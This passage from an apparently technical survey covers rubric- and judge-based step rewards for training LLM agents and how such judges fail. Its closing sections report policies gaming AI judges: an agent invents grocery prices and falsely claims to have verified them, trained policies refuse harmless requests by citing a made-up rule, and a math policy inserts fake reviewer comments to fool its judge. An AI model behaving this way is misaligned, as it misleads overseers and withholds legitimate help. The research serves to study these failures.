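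The gain from 25.2% to 27.7% amounts to 11 of 437 tasks. A different technique raised the score further on its own, to 28.4%. When a response found a revealing input but predicted the wrong output, the researchers used the correct output to teach the model where it had gone wrong. Adding the step scores to this technique brought the result to 28.8%, a difference of two tasks. With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, adding them raised the result by 1.6 points.

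### Rubric feedback during the run

A judge can also tell the agent what is wrong while there is still time to fix it. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that enter machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Its reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, interrupts the agent every 10 or 20 turns and again when it tries to finish.

The reviewer can read everything the agent has done so far, open the agent's files and run its own checks in a separate workspace. It can't see later steps or the Kaggle score. It estimates how likely the agent is to have met each criterion and how much that criterion matters at this stage. The agent receives a message about the important criteria it seems to be failing, with a suggested fix for each.

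Running checks reveals errors that aren't visible in the agent's actions. In one competition, the agent had to sort voice recordings into 12 commands. A wrong file path made every recording load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 of them "unknown" without any error message. The reviewer noticed that the predicted probabilities were identical for every recording, traced the problem to the path and told the agent how to correct it.

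The criteria come from earlier attempts. Claude compared the attempts with the highest and lowest Kaggle rankings on the same task and listed the behaviour that seemed to explain the difference. It then grouped these observations into 17 criteria, such as comparing several kinds of model and validating them properly. The researchers used two more criteria about repeated attempts. The reviewer can also add its own criteria for a particular task. Over four sets of experiments, it added 177, revised one and removed none. As in Contextual Early Reward, past results therefore influence the approval through the rubric, even though the reviewer can't see the result of the attempt it is reviewing.

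The agent, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, made five attempts at each task. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile of the best one:

| Set-up | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier software, each attempt starts afresh | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| Files kept between attempts, no reviewer | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| The same, with DataPRM | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| The same, with a reviewer that can't run code | 63.0 | 31.8 |
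| The same, with a reviewer that can't change the rubric | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| ADAPRA | 69.0 | 36.1 |

ADAPRA's total gain on the easier tasks is 24.5 points, but 16.3 of these come from new software that lets the agent keep its files between attempts. The reviewer adds the other 8.2. It adds 10.6 points on the harder tasks, which are the better test because the criteria came from attempts at the easier ones. These figures are for the best attempt, and picking it requires Kaggle scores that the agent doesn't have. For an average attempt, the reviewer added 9.7 points on the easier tasks and 5.9 on the harder ones.

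More frequent reviews did not always raise the score. With one attempt per task on the easier set, the agent scored 48.4 without a reviewer, 49.9 with a review every 20 turns, 56.4 with one every 10 and 52.7 with one every 5. Naik and colleagues suggest that very frequent reviews interrupt the agent too much. On the harder tasks they reviewed every 20 turns to save money, but the reviewer still accounted for three quarters of the cost.

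None of this changes the agent's weights, and the researchers leave training on the feedback to future work. Without that training, the agent can't gradually learn which evidence satisfies the reviewer, so little can be inferred from these results about whether the rubric would remain reliable as a reward. The reviewer may also be helping simply because it is a capable model debugging another model's work. None of the six main set-ups tests this by giving Claude the same tools without a rubric.

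DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model, also runs code and rates each step as correct, slightly flawed or fatally wrong. Its feedback made the agent do worse than it did with no supervision. Size probably explains part of the gap between DataPRM and Claude. Another likely reason is that in many of the agent's failures, each step was correct on its own. For example, the agent would build a simple model that worked and then stop.

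## Judged steps in research and tool-using agents

The Kaggle competitions that ADAPRA's agent enters end with a score. A research agent, which searches for sources and writes a report, usually gets no such score. Suppose a user asks whether a coastal town should protect itself from floods with a sea wall or by restoring its salt marsh. Two good reports could cite different studies and recommend different things, so there is no answer key. The steps are also hard to check. If a search shows that a popular figure is wrong, the agent can improve the report by leaving the figure out, but the report then shows no sign of that search. Developers therefore depend on AI judges to grade the report, and several methods from 2026 also use judges or written criteria to grade the steps.

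### Rubrics for the finished report

*DEEPRUBRIC* collects evidence before writing the research question and its rubric, because a rubric writer who sees only the question has to guess what a good report would contain. A language model starts from a topic in Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into narrower sub-questions, up to three levels deep, keeping only those it can support with documents. It then writes the research question and the criteria together from this tree of evidence. Some criteria require a particular fact, and others require a comparison or an inference. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, checked the question–rubric pairs, dropping 7.9% and revising 91.5%.

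The judge scores the finished report against the criteria, and the total reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{citation}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The rubric part is the usual weighted average. The citation part measures how well the cited sources support the claims, and the search part encourages the agent to use its search tools enough. All four parts are combined into one score for the whole attempt.

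The trained agent, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 68.3 on three research benchmarks. DR Tulu, an earlier agent of the same size whose rubrics changed during training, averaged 68.2 but used about 13 times as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Some of that gap comes from differences in hardware and search tools. DR Tulu also used about seven times as many attempts, a count that doesn't depend on either. Before reinforcement learning, the newer agent was trained to imitate GPT-5.1's work on 200 questions, which raised its average from 40.6 to 60.8. Reinforcement learning added the remaining 7.5 points.

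In a shorter training run on the same questions, rubrics from the evidence tree led to an average of 67.1, compared with 64.8 for rubrics written from the question alone and 63.3 for rubrics written from the question plus search results. This comparison somewhat favours the tree rubrics, because the questions also came from the trees. A more direct test used 750 reports in which the researchers had changed three to five facts. The tree rubrics scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time, against 86.8% for the search-based rubrics.

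### What a single search is worth

Zhu and colleagues trained their agent, Dr.Credit, on DeepRubric's questions and criteria, but also gave credit to each step of the research. When the agent opens a web page, an AI judge rates, one criterion at a time, how much the page adds to the evidence already gathered. The judge reads the question, the criterion and its reference evidence, the agent's reasoning, extracts from the page, and a running list of the support found so far. It doesn't see later steps or the final report. The page gets 0.5 for each criterion to which it adds strong new evidence, 0.2 for each to which it adds partial evidence, and nothing for repetition, up to a total of 1.

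A search gets the credit of any page it returned that the agent later opened, plus 0.1 for each criterion that the short previews of unopened results support. The total is again at most 1.

Suppose the rubric for the flood question has three criteria: the report should give a measured figure for how much marshes weaken waves, state what a sea wall costs to maintain, and compare the two options in a storm. The table shows how Dr.Credit and two simpler rules score the same research. In one of the simpler rules, a judge rates each action before seeing its result. The other credits a step if the final report cites what that step found. The judge's ratings are invented.

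| Step | Looked sensible beforehand | Dr.Credit | Report cites what it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for measurements of waves crossing marshes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Open a study with a measured figure and a remark about storms | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Open another study that repeats the figure | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Trace a popular claim to its source and find that its authors withdrew it | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
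| Search for the upkeep cost of sea walls and find only adverts | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A judge that rates actions before seeing their results gives the two searches the same score, because both were reasonable and their results differed only by luck. But it would also keep rewarding searches that sound good and never find anything. The citation rule avoids this, but it rewards finding a redundant study and gives no credit for work that kept a false claim out of the report. It also lets the agent raise an earlier search's credit by citing whatever that search found.

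Dr.Credit doesn't depend on citations, and the running list stops it from rewarding the same figure twice. It still gives no credit for tracing the withdrawn claim, because no criterion mentions that claim. Its judge sees the direct result of opening a page, much as Shah suggested for MONA, but the credit for a search also depends on which pages the agent opens afterwards.

#### How the credit enters training

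Zhu and colleagues kept a reward for the final report and based 70% of that reward on the rubric. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage that every step shares. They normalized the evidence credits separately, across all the research steps in a group of eight attempts, and added the result to the shared advantage.

If all eight attempts had the same mix of credits as the table, each step worth 0.7 would get +1.22 and each step worth 0 would get −0.82. In an attempt whose report earned an advantage of −0.5, the successful search would total +0.72, so training would reinforce it even though the agent wrote the report badly. Tracing the withdrawn claim would total −1.32, so training would discourage it.

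#### Results

All the agents in this table started from the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and the scores are averages over four research benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.4 |
| GRPO on the final report | 58.2 |
| The same, with credit for opened pages | 59.7 |
| The same, with page credit passed back to searches | 60.4 |
| Dr.Credit, which also credits search previews | 61.7 |
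| Dr.Credit, with each step sharing the credit of later steps | 59.9 |

Models other than the training judge graded three of the four benchmarks. Gains over GRPO on those three were 2.9 to 4.4 points, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from learning the training judge's preferences.

The last row reports a direct test of whether a step should get credit for what follows. Zhu and colleagues gave each step a share of the evidence credit earned afterwards, reduced by 5% for every step in between. This lowered the score on all four benchmarks. Early searches would have received credit for almost everything the agent found later, which may have brought back much of the noise that step credit is meant to remove.

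In another test, the research steps received only their evidence credit, and the report's score trained only the writing of the report. This version scored 2.3 points lower than the full method on three benchmarks. Removing the evidence credit and keeping the report's score lowered the result by 3.5 points, so evidence credit alone trained the research better than the report's score alone. The first version is close to myopic training, except that credit still passes from pages to the searches that found them. Clearing the running list of evidence before each page lowered the score by 3.0 points.

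Dr.Credit also learned to do less research, going from 13.2 turns per attempt early in training to 7.8 near the end. With a limit of eight research turns, its reports scored 67.7 on held-out DeepRubric questions. The GRPO agent's best score was 66.4, with a limit of twelve turns. Training took 64 hours instead of 75 because the attempts were shorter, even though the judge made about 29 assessments per attempt. However, the judge ran on separate machines, so the training times don't reflect all the computation used.

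### Criteria from the agent's own attempts

Dr.Credit's rubrics stay the same throughout training, but in *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) a judge writes new criteria while the agent trains. *DRACO* uses AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine apps that an agent operates by writing code. AppWorld has tests that show whether a task succeeded, but *DRACO* uses them only for evaluation.

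The agent makes six attempts at a task. GPT-5.4 proposes criteria based on the instructions, then reads each attempt and adds the sub-goals and mistakes it finds there. After merging duplicates, it judges every completed attempt on every criterion that applies and names the steps responsible for each verdict. The software then drops any criterion that no attempt failed. If an attempt passes $p$ of the remaining criteria and fails $f$, its reward is

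$$R = \frac{p-f}{p+f}$$

GRPO converts these rewards into one advantage per attempt, and DRACO redistributes it across the attempt's steps. Suppose an attempt has an advantage of +1 and three steps of equal length. It passed every criterion that GPT-5.4 linked to the first step, half of those linked to the second, and none of those linked to the third. The steps get advantages of +2, +1 and 0, respectively. If the attempt's advantage were −1, they would get 0, −1 and −2. As with the reweighting for code repair, a good step in a poor attempt can avoid a negative advantage but can't get a positive one, whereas in Dr.Credit it can.

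Gandhi and colleagues call their method outcome-blind because no test result affects the reward. But the method still involves hindsight, because the judge sees the whole attempt, including what the apps returned, and can often tell whether the agent succeeded. The judge's criteria also come from attempts that have already ended.

The table shows the share of tasks that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed. All the training was on AppWorld, and the banking tasks come from a separate benchmark of customer service:

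| Training reward | AppWorld, standard tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks with unseen apps | Banking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Official tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric, one score per attempt | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric, credit by step | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| New criteria, one score per attempt | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
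| DRACO: new criteria, credit by step | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

DRACO did better than training on the tests in all three columns. One likely reason is that the criteria can still separate six attempts that all pass or all fail the tests. New criteria also stay informative for longer than a fixed rubric. The agent trained on a fixed rubric met about 95% of it within 25 training steps.

The effect of step credit is less certain. It added 3.2 points on the standard tasks when the criteria were new but only 0.8 with a fixed rubric, and it lowered the fixed-rubric results in the other two columns. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the weaker fixed-rubric results to general criteria, which rarely point to particular steps. This makes sense, but they didn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Even random rewards raised the standard score from 69.4% to 74.0%, so a gain of a few points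 is weak evidence that a reward carried useful information. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that better final results don't prove that the credit went to the right steps.

GPT-5.4's judging cost $1,607 over 100 training steps. When the model being trained judged itself instead, the cost fell to $316, and the agent completed 81.1% of the standard tasks, slightly more than with the official tests. The self-judge tended to be lenient. A simpler version passed 30.4% of the criteria GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. In training, Gandhi and colleagues therefore had the model judge each attempt three times and accepted a pass only if all three verdicts agreed.

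### Criteria written before training

Judging every attempt is expensive. A weak agent also fails almost every attempt. Zhang and colleagues found that 96.5% of a small model's early attempts at several kinds of task failed, and that 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success, so plain GRPO got no signal from them. But human annotators and a strong AI judge found useful signals, such as a valid action or some progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts.

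The TRCA method uses a language model only before training, to write criteria for each type of task. Evidence criteria reward the agent for finding relevant information, execution criteria reward it for completing a necessary operation, and invalidity criteria penalize actions the environment can't carry out. If the task is to put a clean mug on a shelf, for example, finding the mug could count as evidence and washing it as execution. During training, the software checks each action and its immediate result against these criteria without calling a judge.

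The reward for a step combines two parts:

$$r_t = 0.2\,r_t^{\text{every time}} + 0.8\,r_t^{\text{first time}}$$

If washing the mug is worth 1, the agent gets 1 the first time and 0.2 if it washes the mug again. Giving no reward for repetition lowered the success rate on household chores from 92.0% to 88.3%. This may be because only the repeatable part of the reward penalizes invalid actions.

In TRCA, Zhang and colleagues add the step rewards to the final reward for success and credit each step with its own reward plus a discounted sum of all later rewards. They compare this total with those of other steps taken in similar situations, then add the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. If no attempt in the group succeeds, the GRPO advantage is zero and the criteria provide the entire signal.

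With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRCA completed 92.0% of the chores in ALFWorld, compared with 91.7% for GraphGPO and 77.9% for GRPO. GraphGPO assigns credit using the paths that led to success, and TRCA's lead over it is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Huo and colleagues' method, which has no rubric, reached 95.3% with a model of the same size. TRCA's advantage is clearer in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it bought exactly the right product 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for GraphGPO and 71.4% for GRPO.

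Zhang and colleagues also tested TRCA on seven sets of questions that an agent answers by searching. With a 3-billion-parameter model, TRCA averaged 45.4% correct, compared with 43.5% for the best earlier method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, at 48.4% compared with 47.3%. These questions have short answers that software can check, so the results don't show that criteria written in advance would work for open-ended reports.

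### A rubric writer that learns with the agent

Fixed criteria can become outdated as an agent improves. An agent that has learned to search may start making subtler mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric model alongside the agent so that the criteria can adjust as the agent changes.

One of their example questions asks for the founding year of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor, so the agent has to identify the university first. The rubric model can score each action before its result arrives, using only the question, what has happened so far and the action itself. It writes three criteria for the action, scores each from −1 to 1, and averages them to get the step's score $s_t$.

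This looks like foresight approval, but Tian and colleagues train the scores to add up to the outcome $R$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rubric model's training error for an attempt is

$$\left(\sum_t s_t - R\right)^2$$

The rubric model first learns from criteria and scores written by GPT-5.4, which are adjusted to fit the outcomes. It then keeps training on the agent's new attempts. For the first few passes through the data, the agent learns directly from whether its answers are correct. After that, it learns only from the step scores, and the correct answers affect it through the rubric model.

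#### Why the scores mostly redistribute the outcome

Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, minus an average for steps at the same stage. Suppose the agent makes a good search for the university (0.6) and a fair search for the founding year (0.3), then gives a wrong answer (−0.9). The scores add up to 0, as they should for a failure. Before the average is subtracted, the steps get credits of 0, −0.6 and −0.9, because the later scores cancel the good search's 0.6.

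This holds whenever the scores fit the outcome exactly. The credit for any step is then

$$\sum_{k \ge t} s_k = R - \sum_{k<t} s_k$$

The scores subtracted on the right belong to earlier steps, which the current action can't change. They act as a baseline, so they can make the updates more or less noisy but don't change which action has the highest expected credit. ARCO is a slight exception because it uses a different average for an attempt's last action than for its searches. Apart from that difference, a perfectly trained rubric model would only supply a denser version of the outcome reward. The rubric model's own standards affect what the agent learns only to the extent that its scores don't fit the outcomes.

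Requiring the step scores to add up to the total also doesn't determine how the total is divided between steps. A success with a total of 1 could be divided into 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, or into 1, −1 and 1. The rubric model can only choose between these using its initial training and patterns across many attempts.

#### Results

Tian and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 questions. The table gives the share that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly on HotpotQA, where each question requires combining two facts:

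| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.4% |
| Fixed rubric and fixed judge, one score per attempt | 38.0% |
| Best method rewarding only correct answers | 41.0% |
| ARCO | 42.8% |
| ARCO with the same three criteria for every step | 38.0% |
| ARCO with scores but no written criteria | 39.8% |
| ARCO with criteria that ignore earlier steps | 41.6% |

ARCO beat training on correct answers by nine questions out of 500. It also led on the other two sets and with a different base model, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. This consistency is more persuasive than any single difference. Tian and colleagues reported each method's score from the checkpoint that did best on the evaluation questions, which tends to make all the scores somewhat too high.

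Writing criteria for each action seems to help, and the model that writes them doesn't need to be large. Agents trained using a 0.6-billion-parameter rubric model did as well as those trained using a 4-billion-parameter one. Adding more criteria didn't help. When the model wrote nine per step, they covered only about three distinct ideas.

Tian and colleagues also tested whether the criteria were specific to the actions they scored. They gave another model a rubric and four actions from the same attempt, and it picked the action the rubric scored 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the criteria were therefore too general to identify the action, which limits how much a developer can learn by reading them.

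### Action rewards in released models

Developers of two models released in July 2026 describe how they evaluate actions during training. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), from the Nanbeige LLM Lab, part of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, uses rubrics to score individual turns in tool use, searching, office work and coding. The rubrics cover such things as whether a tool call is accurate and how much new information a turn provides. The scores serve as process rewards alongside the outcome reward.

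Over this stage of training, the rate of action errors fell by about 20% from its starting level, and the score on Nanbeige's own validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The lab doesn't compare this with training on outcomes alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the action rubrics. It also restricted this stage to fairly easy, short tasks because they gave steadier training and larger gains. In describing this stage, the lab doesn't specify which model applies the rubrics or whether that model sees later turns.

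Nanbeige had already used verdicts on single turns in an earlier stage, when the model learned by imitating successful attempts. If a rubric or an error message showed that a turn was unreliable, the model didn't learn to imitate it, but the turn stayed in its context, so the model could still learn to recover from the mistake.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a coarser use of step checks. Its software starts checking an attempt while the agent is still working, which saves time at the end. But each attempt gets a single reward of 0 or 1 from rules or a rubric, so the steps checked early receive no separate credit.

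The Huawei team selects its judges by how they would affect training as well as by their average accuracy. Suppose two attempts deserve 0.6 and 0.5, and a judge gives them 0.5 and 0.6. Each score is off by only 0.1, but GRPO would reinforce the worse attempt and discourage the better one. The team measures how often a judge reverses an advantage like this. It also measures how well the judge applies individual criteria, ranks attempts, preserves the sizes of advantages and repeats its own scores. A judge has to reach a minimum on all five measures, so a good result on one can't make up for a serious weakness in another.

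When every attempt at a task fails, AgentOmnia's agent restarts partway through a known successful attempt and tries to finish it. The software moves the starting point closer to the end if the task is still too hard, and further back as the agent improves. This lets the agent learn from hard tasks without a judge that scores each step. The team reports that its 30-billion-parameter model rose from 22.9% to 41.7% on average over four agent benchmarks, but the training included a large amount of imitation, and no experiment isolates the effect of the reward system.

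To find behaviour worth rewarding or penalizing, the team also compares successful attempts with failed ones. On some tasks, up to 10% of tool calls were invalid, and more than 70% of those occurred in failed attempts, so the team proposes a reward for valid calls. It uses another language model to audit suspiciously high rewards. In one attempt at planning purchases, the agent invented prices for unlisted groceries and then claimed to have verified the total.

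## Training against an AI judge

The agent that invented grocery prices also claimed to have verified them, and its judge accepted the claim. Training reinforces any behavior that earns a high score, including behavior the judge scored highly by mistake. Developers therefore need to know how often a judge is right about ordinary attempts, and how often it is still right after a policy has trained on its scores.

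A judge can be much less accurate after the agent trains against it than before. Suppose a judge reads 100 attempts at hard tasks. It correctly approves 20 good ones and rejects 79 bad ones, but it approves one bad attempt that ends with a confident statement that everything has been checked, so it is 99% accurate. GRPO then makes the agent more likely to write that statement. If the statement wins approval on any task, while a good attempt needs skill the agent often lacks, training can spread it until every attempt contains it. The judge then approves everything, and if the agent has learned nothing else, only 20% of its attempts are good, so the judge is 20% accurate.

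### Accuracy on ordinary trajectories

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair address the same task with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one, so guessing would be right half the time. Some of the worse trajectories are good ones with a small flaw added, which probably makes those pairs harder to judge than pairs of random trajectories.

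The table shows how often three judges picked correctly. Qwen-Plus and GPT-5 are general chat models, and Inf-ORM is a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters.

| Task type | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 | Inf-ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one turn, easy | 84.6% | 83.9% | 79.9% |
| Planning, one turn, hard | 74.7% | 62.2% | 74.1% |
| Planning, several turns, easy | 68.4% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Planning, several turns, hard | 68.8% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
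| Recovering from errors | 73.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 55.9% | 84.8% | 58.5% |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 63.7% | 69.7% | 66.9% |
| Average | 70.0% | 68.5% | 69.2% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average of all the judges tested but was barely better than random guessing at recognizing a good refusal. GPT-5 was the best at recognizing good refusals but worse than random guessing on hard multi-turn planning. These two categories contain only 51 and 73 pairs, so small differences in their scores mean little.

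The judges' accuracy held fairly steady for inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens. Beyond 32,000 tokens it dropped sharply, and several judges did worse than guessing. Few of the pairs are that long, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Judges that compare two attempts have to read both, and their accuracy fell more steeply than that of scalar models, which read one at a time. Coding trajectories in the SWE-bench set-up described earlier average 131,000 tokens, far longer than anything in this benchmark.

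Some of the judges' mistakes followed a pattern that a policy could exploit. The judges favoured attempts with unnecessary tool calls over direct answers, gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing it, and missed that a user had changed the request halfway through.

#### Judging single steps

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested judges on 8,509 individual steps from 1,000 trajectories. People had labelled each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. After a mistake, every later step that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected the mistake. The best of 20 judges, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, got these results:

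| Task type | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from Wikipedia | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| Research with web tools | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| Calling software functions | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| Customer service | 83.4% | 63.6% |
| All steps | 81.6% | 65.8% |

The published proportions imply that a judge that called every step helpful would have scored roughly 63%, so 81.6% is less impressive than it looks beside the 89.1% agreement between two people labelling the same step. The task in the last column is harder, because the judge has to find where an attempt first went wrong or recognize that it never did. A step reward needs this information to penalize the right step.

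The judges tended to approve, and often called neutral steps helpful. Fan and colleagues point out that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores what it found. Their judges could read the whole trajectory, whereas a judge giving foresight approval would have to rate each step without seeing what followed.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, shows which part of judging a step is hard. It divides 305 desktop tasks into about nine subgoals each, such as adding a chart to a spreadsheet. For each step of a trajectory, the judge names the subgoal the agent is pursuing, then decides whether that subgoal is achievable, whether the step makes progress towards it and whether the step completes it. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge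 can't score well by always choosing the more common answer.

| Question about the step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal achievable? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

Both judges recognize a finished subgoal nearly as well as people do, but they are much worse at recognizing progress towards one. Most step rewards are meant to measure progress. Some of the gap reflects ambiguity, since a step can add both a feature and a bug, but people still agreed with each other far more than the judges agreed with them.

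More reasoning helped Sol recognize progress but made it worse at noticing that a subgoal was impossible. People marked the subgoal as unachievable in 15.3% of steps, while Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. Cost also pushes developers towards Luna, the weaker judge, because one pass over the benchmark cost about $15 with Luna and about $250 with Sol at the highest setting. Contextual Early Reward also uses Luna as its judge, though not for single steps.

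### Accuracy after training

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy recalled a model that trained on math problems with a language model as its judge. The reward suddenly jumped to its maximum because the judge was giving full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into meaningless repeated letters. The judge had never seen such text in its own training, so the score it gave was arbitrary.

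Karpathy concluded that developers can train against such a judge for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He didn't name the models or give measurements, and his limit seems too low for some set-ups. Gunjal and colleagues trained on rubric scores for 300 steps, and their policy still improved on science questions with fixed answers.

#### Judges that reason and judges that don't

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) is a controlled study of a longer training run. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, a stand-in for what developers want, and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, which run from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to reason by imitating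 the gold judge. Small policies then trained on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored their answers to new prompts.

Agreement in this table is 100 if a judge matches the gold judge perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance:

| Judge used in training | Agreement before policy training | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
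| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |

In almost every case, the policies ended up with nearly full marks from the judges that trained them. Agreement measured beforehand did not predict whether the gold judge's scores would fall. The judge in the last row had the lowest agreement of the five, yet the gold judge's scores for its policies kept rising. Using a larger judge only delayed the fall. The rubrics improved agreement, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the original policy prevented it.

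The policies in the last two rows had also failed, although their scores didn't show it. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from one of them and found that it consistently refused harmless requests. It claimed that a made-up rule forbade them, then praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn it about the pattern.

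The same policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. That put it above Gemini 2.5. The policy had never trained against gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1. Its training judge may have inherited some of the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, but this can't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled too.

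A second AI judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Models other than Dr.Credit's training judge graded most of its results, which made them look more convincing. Such grading is still useful evidence, because many exploits that work on one judge don't work on others, but someone also has to read the reports.

#### A judge weaker than the policy

On math problems with known answers, a judge's verdicts can be checked for accuracy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper from August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. It read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the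 share of "yes" votes. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

Accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that imitated the judge or another reviewer. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

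Kenton and colleagues also found that when they trained on a fifth of the problems, the skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that hacking carries over so easily because a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics.

### Why myopic training does not help

In both experiments the policy wrote one response and got one score. The training was already myopic, because there were no later rewards to prepare for, but the judges still failed. These failures were single-step reward hacks, which MONA does not prevent.

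The same thing can happen at every step of an agent's work. Suppose the agent repairing the calendar program makes a wrong edit and adds a confident remark that it has confirmed the leap-year rule. If the remark raises the judge's score for the edit from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent immediately receives the extra 0.4 as reward. Under ordinary training, the failed tests at the end would count against both the edit and the remark, but under myopic training they count only against the last step, so the judge is the only protection against a bad earlier step.

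#### Whether more judgments are easier to fool

Farquhar and colleagues assumed that a single action is easier to evaluate than a long plan. But judging every step gives an agent more opportunities to find one of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly approves 5% of bad steps and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of approving at least one of 20 bad steps (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice the errors won't be independent, since a remark that fools the judge once will probably fool it again. The more serious problem may be how quickly the policy learns to exploit these errors. With 20 scores per attempt, it tests the judge 20 times as often, and separate credit for each step reinforces the specific step that fooled the judge, just as it reinforces good steps.

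There is some evidence that step judgments add useful information. Fan and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at each research question. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose correctly 56.6% of the time when it predicted only whether each attempt had succeeded. This rose to 64.2% when it also used its verdicts on the steps to choose among the attempts it expected to succeed. The same change raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 56.6% to 58.5%. In mathematics, Xie and colleagues also got better results from training with step-wise rubric scores than with a single rubric score.

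Shorter inputs are also easier for judges, as Wang and colleagues found with Plan-RewardBench. But judging step 60 properly means reading the 59 steps before it, so the input for a late step is long. In *OSWorld-Pro*, judges were better at recognizing a completed subgoal than a step towards it, which suggests that a small result is easier to judge than a small action.

Kenton and colleagues tried to make the judge's task easier by having the policy write short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and later fell faster. They suspect the format used up capacity the policy needed for reasoning. The judge still gave one verdict per solution, so this is only indirect evidence about step rewards. Gan and colleagues found more direct evidence of a problem when their test-writing model learned to leave its analysis almost empty if every response earned step scores.

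Nobody appears to have run the decisive experiment, which would train a policy against the same judge until the judge fails, once with a score for every step and once with a single score for the whole attempt. The existing evidence suggests that scoring smaller steps helps when the judge can check something definite about each one. When the judge has to rate progress subjectively, scoring smaller steps may just give the policy more chances to influence the ratings.

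### Judges that check facts

One remedy is to let the judge gather its own evidence. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents ReVeR, whose judge can run Python programs. The judge runs code to count words or check a format, and reads the answer to assess qualities such as relevance. Requirements come first in the score, so an answer that meets three of them always beats one that meets two, however elegant the second is.

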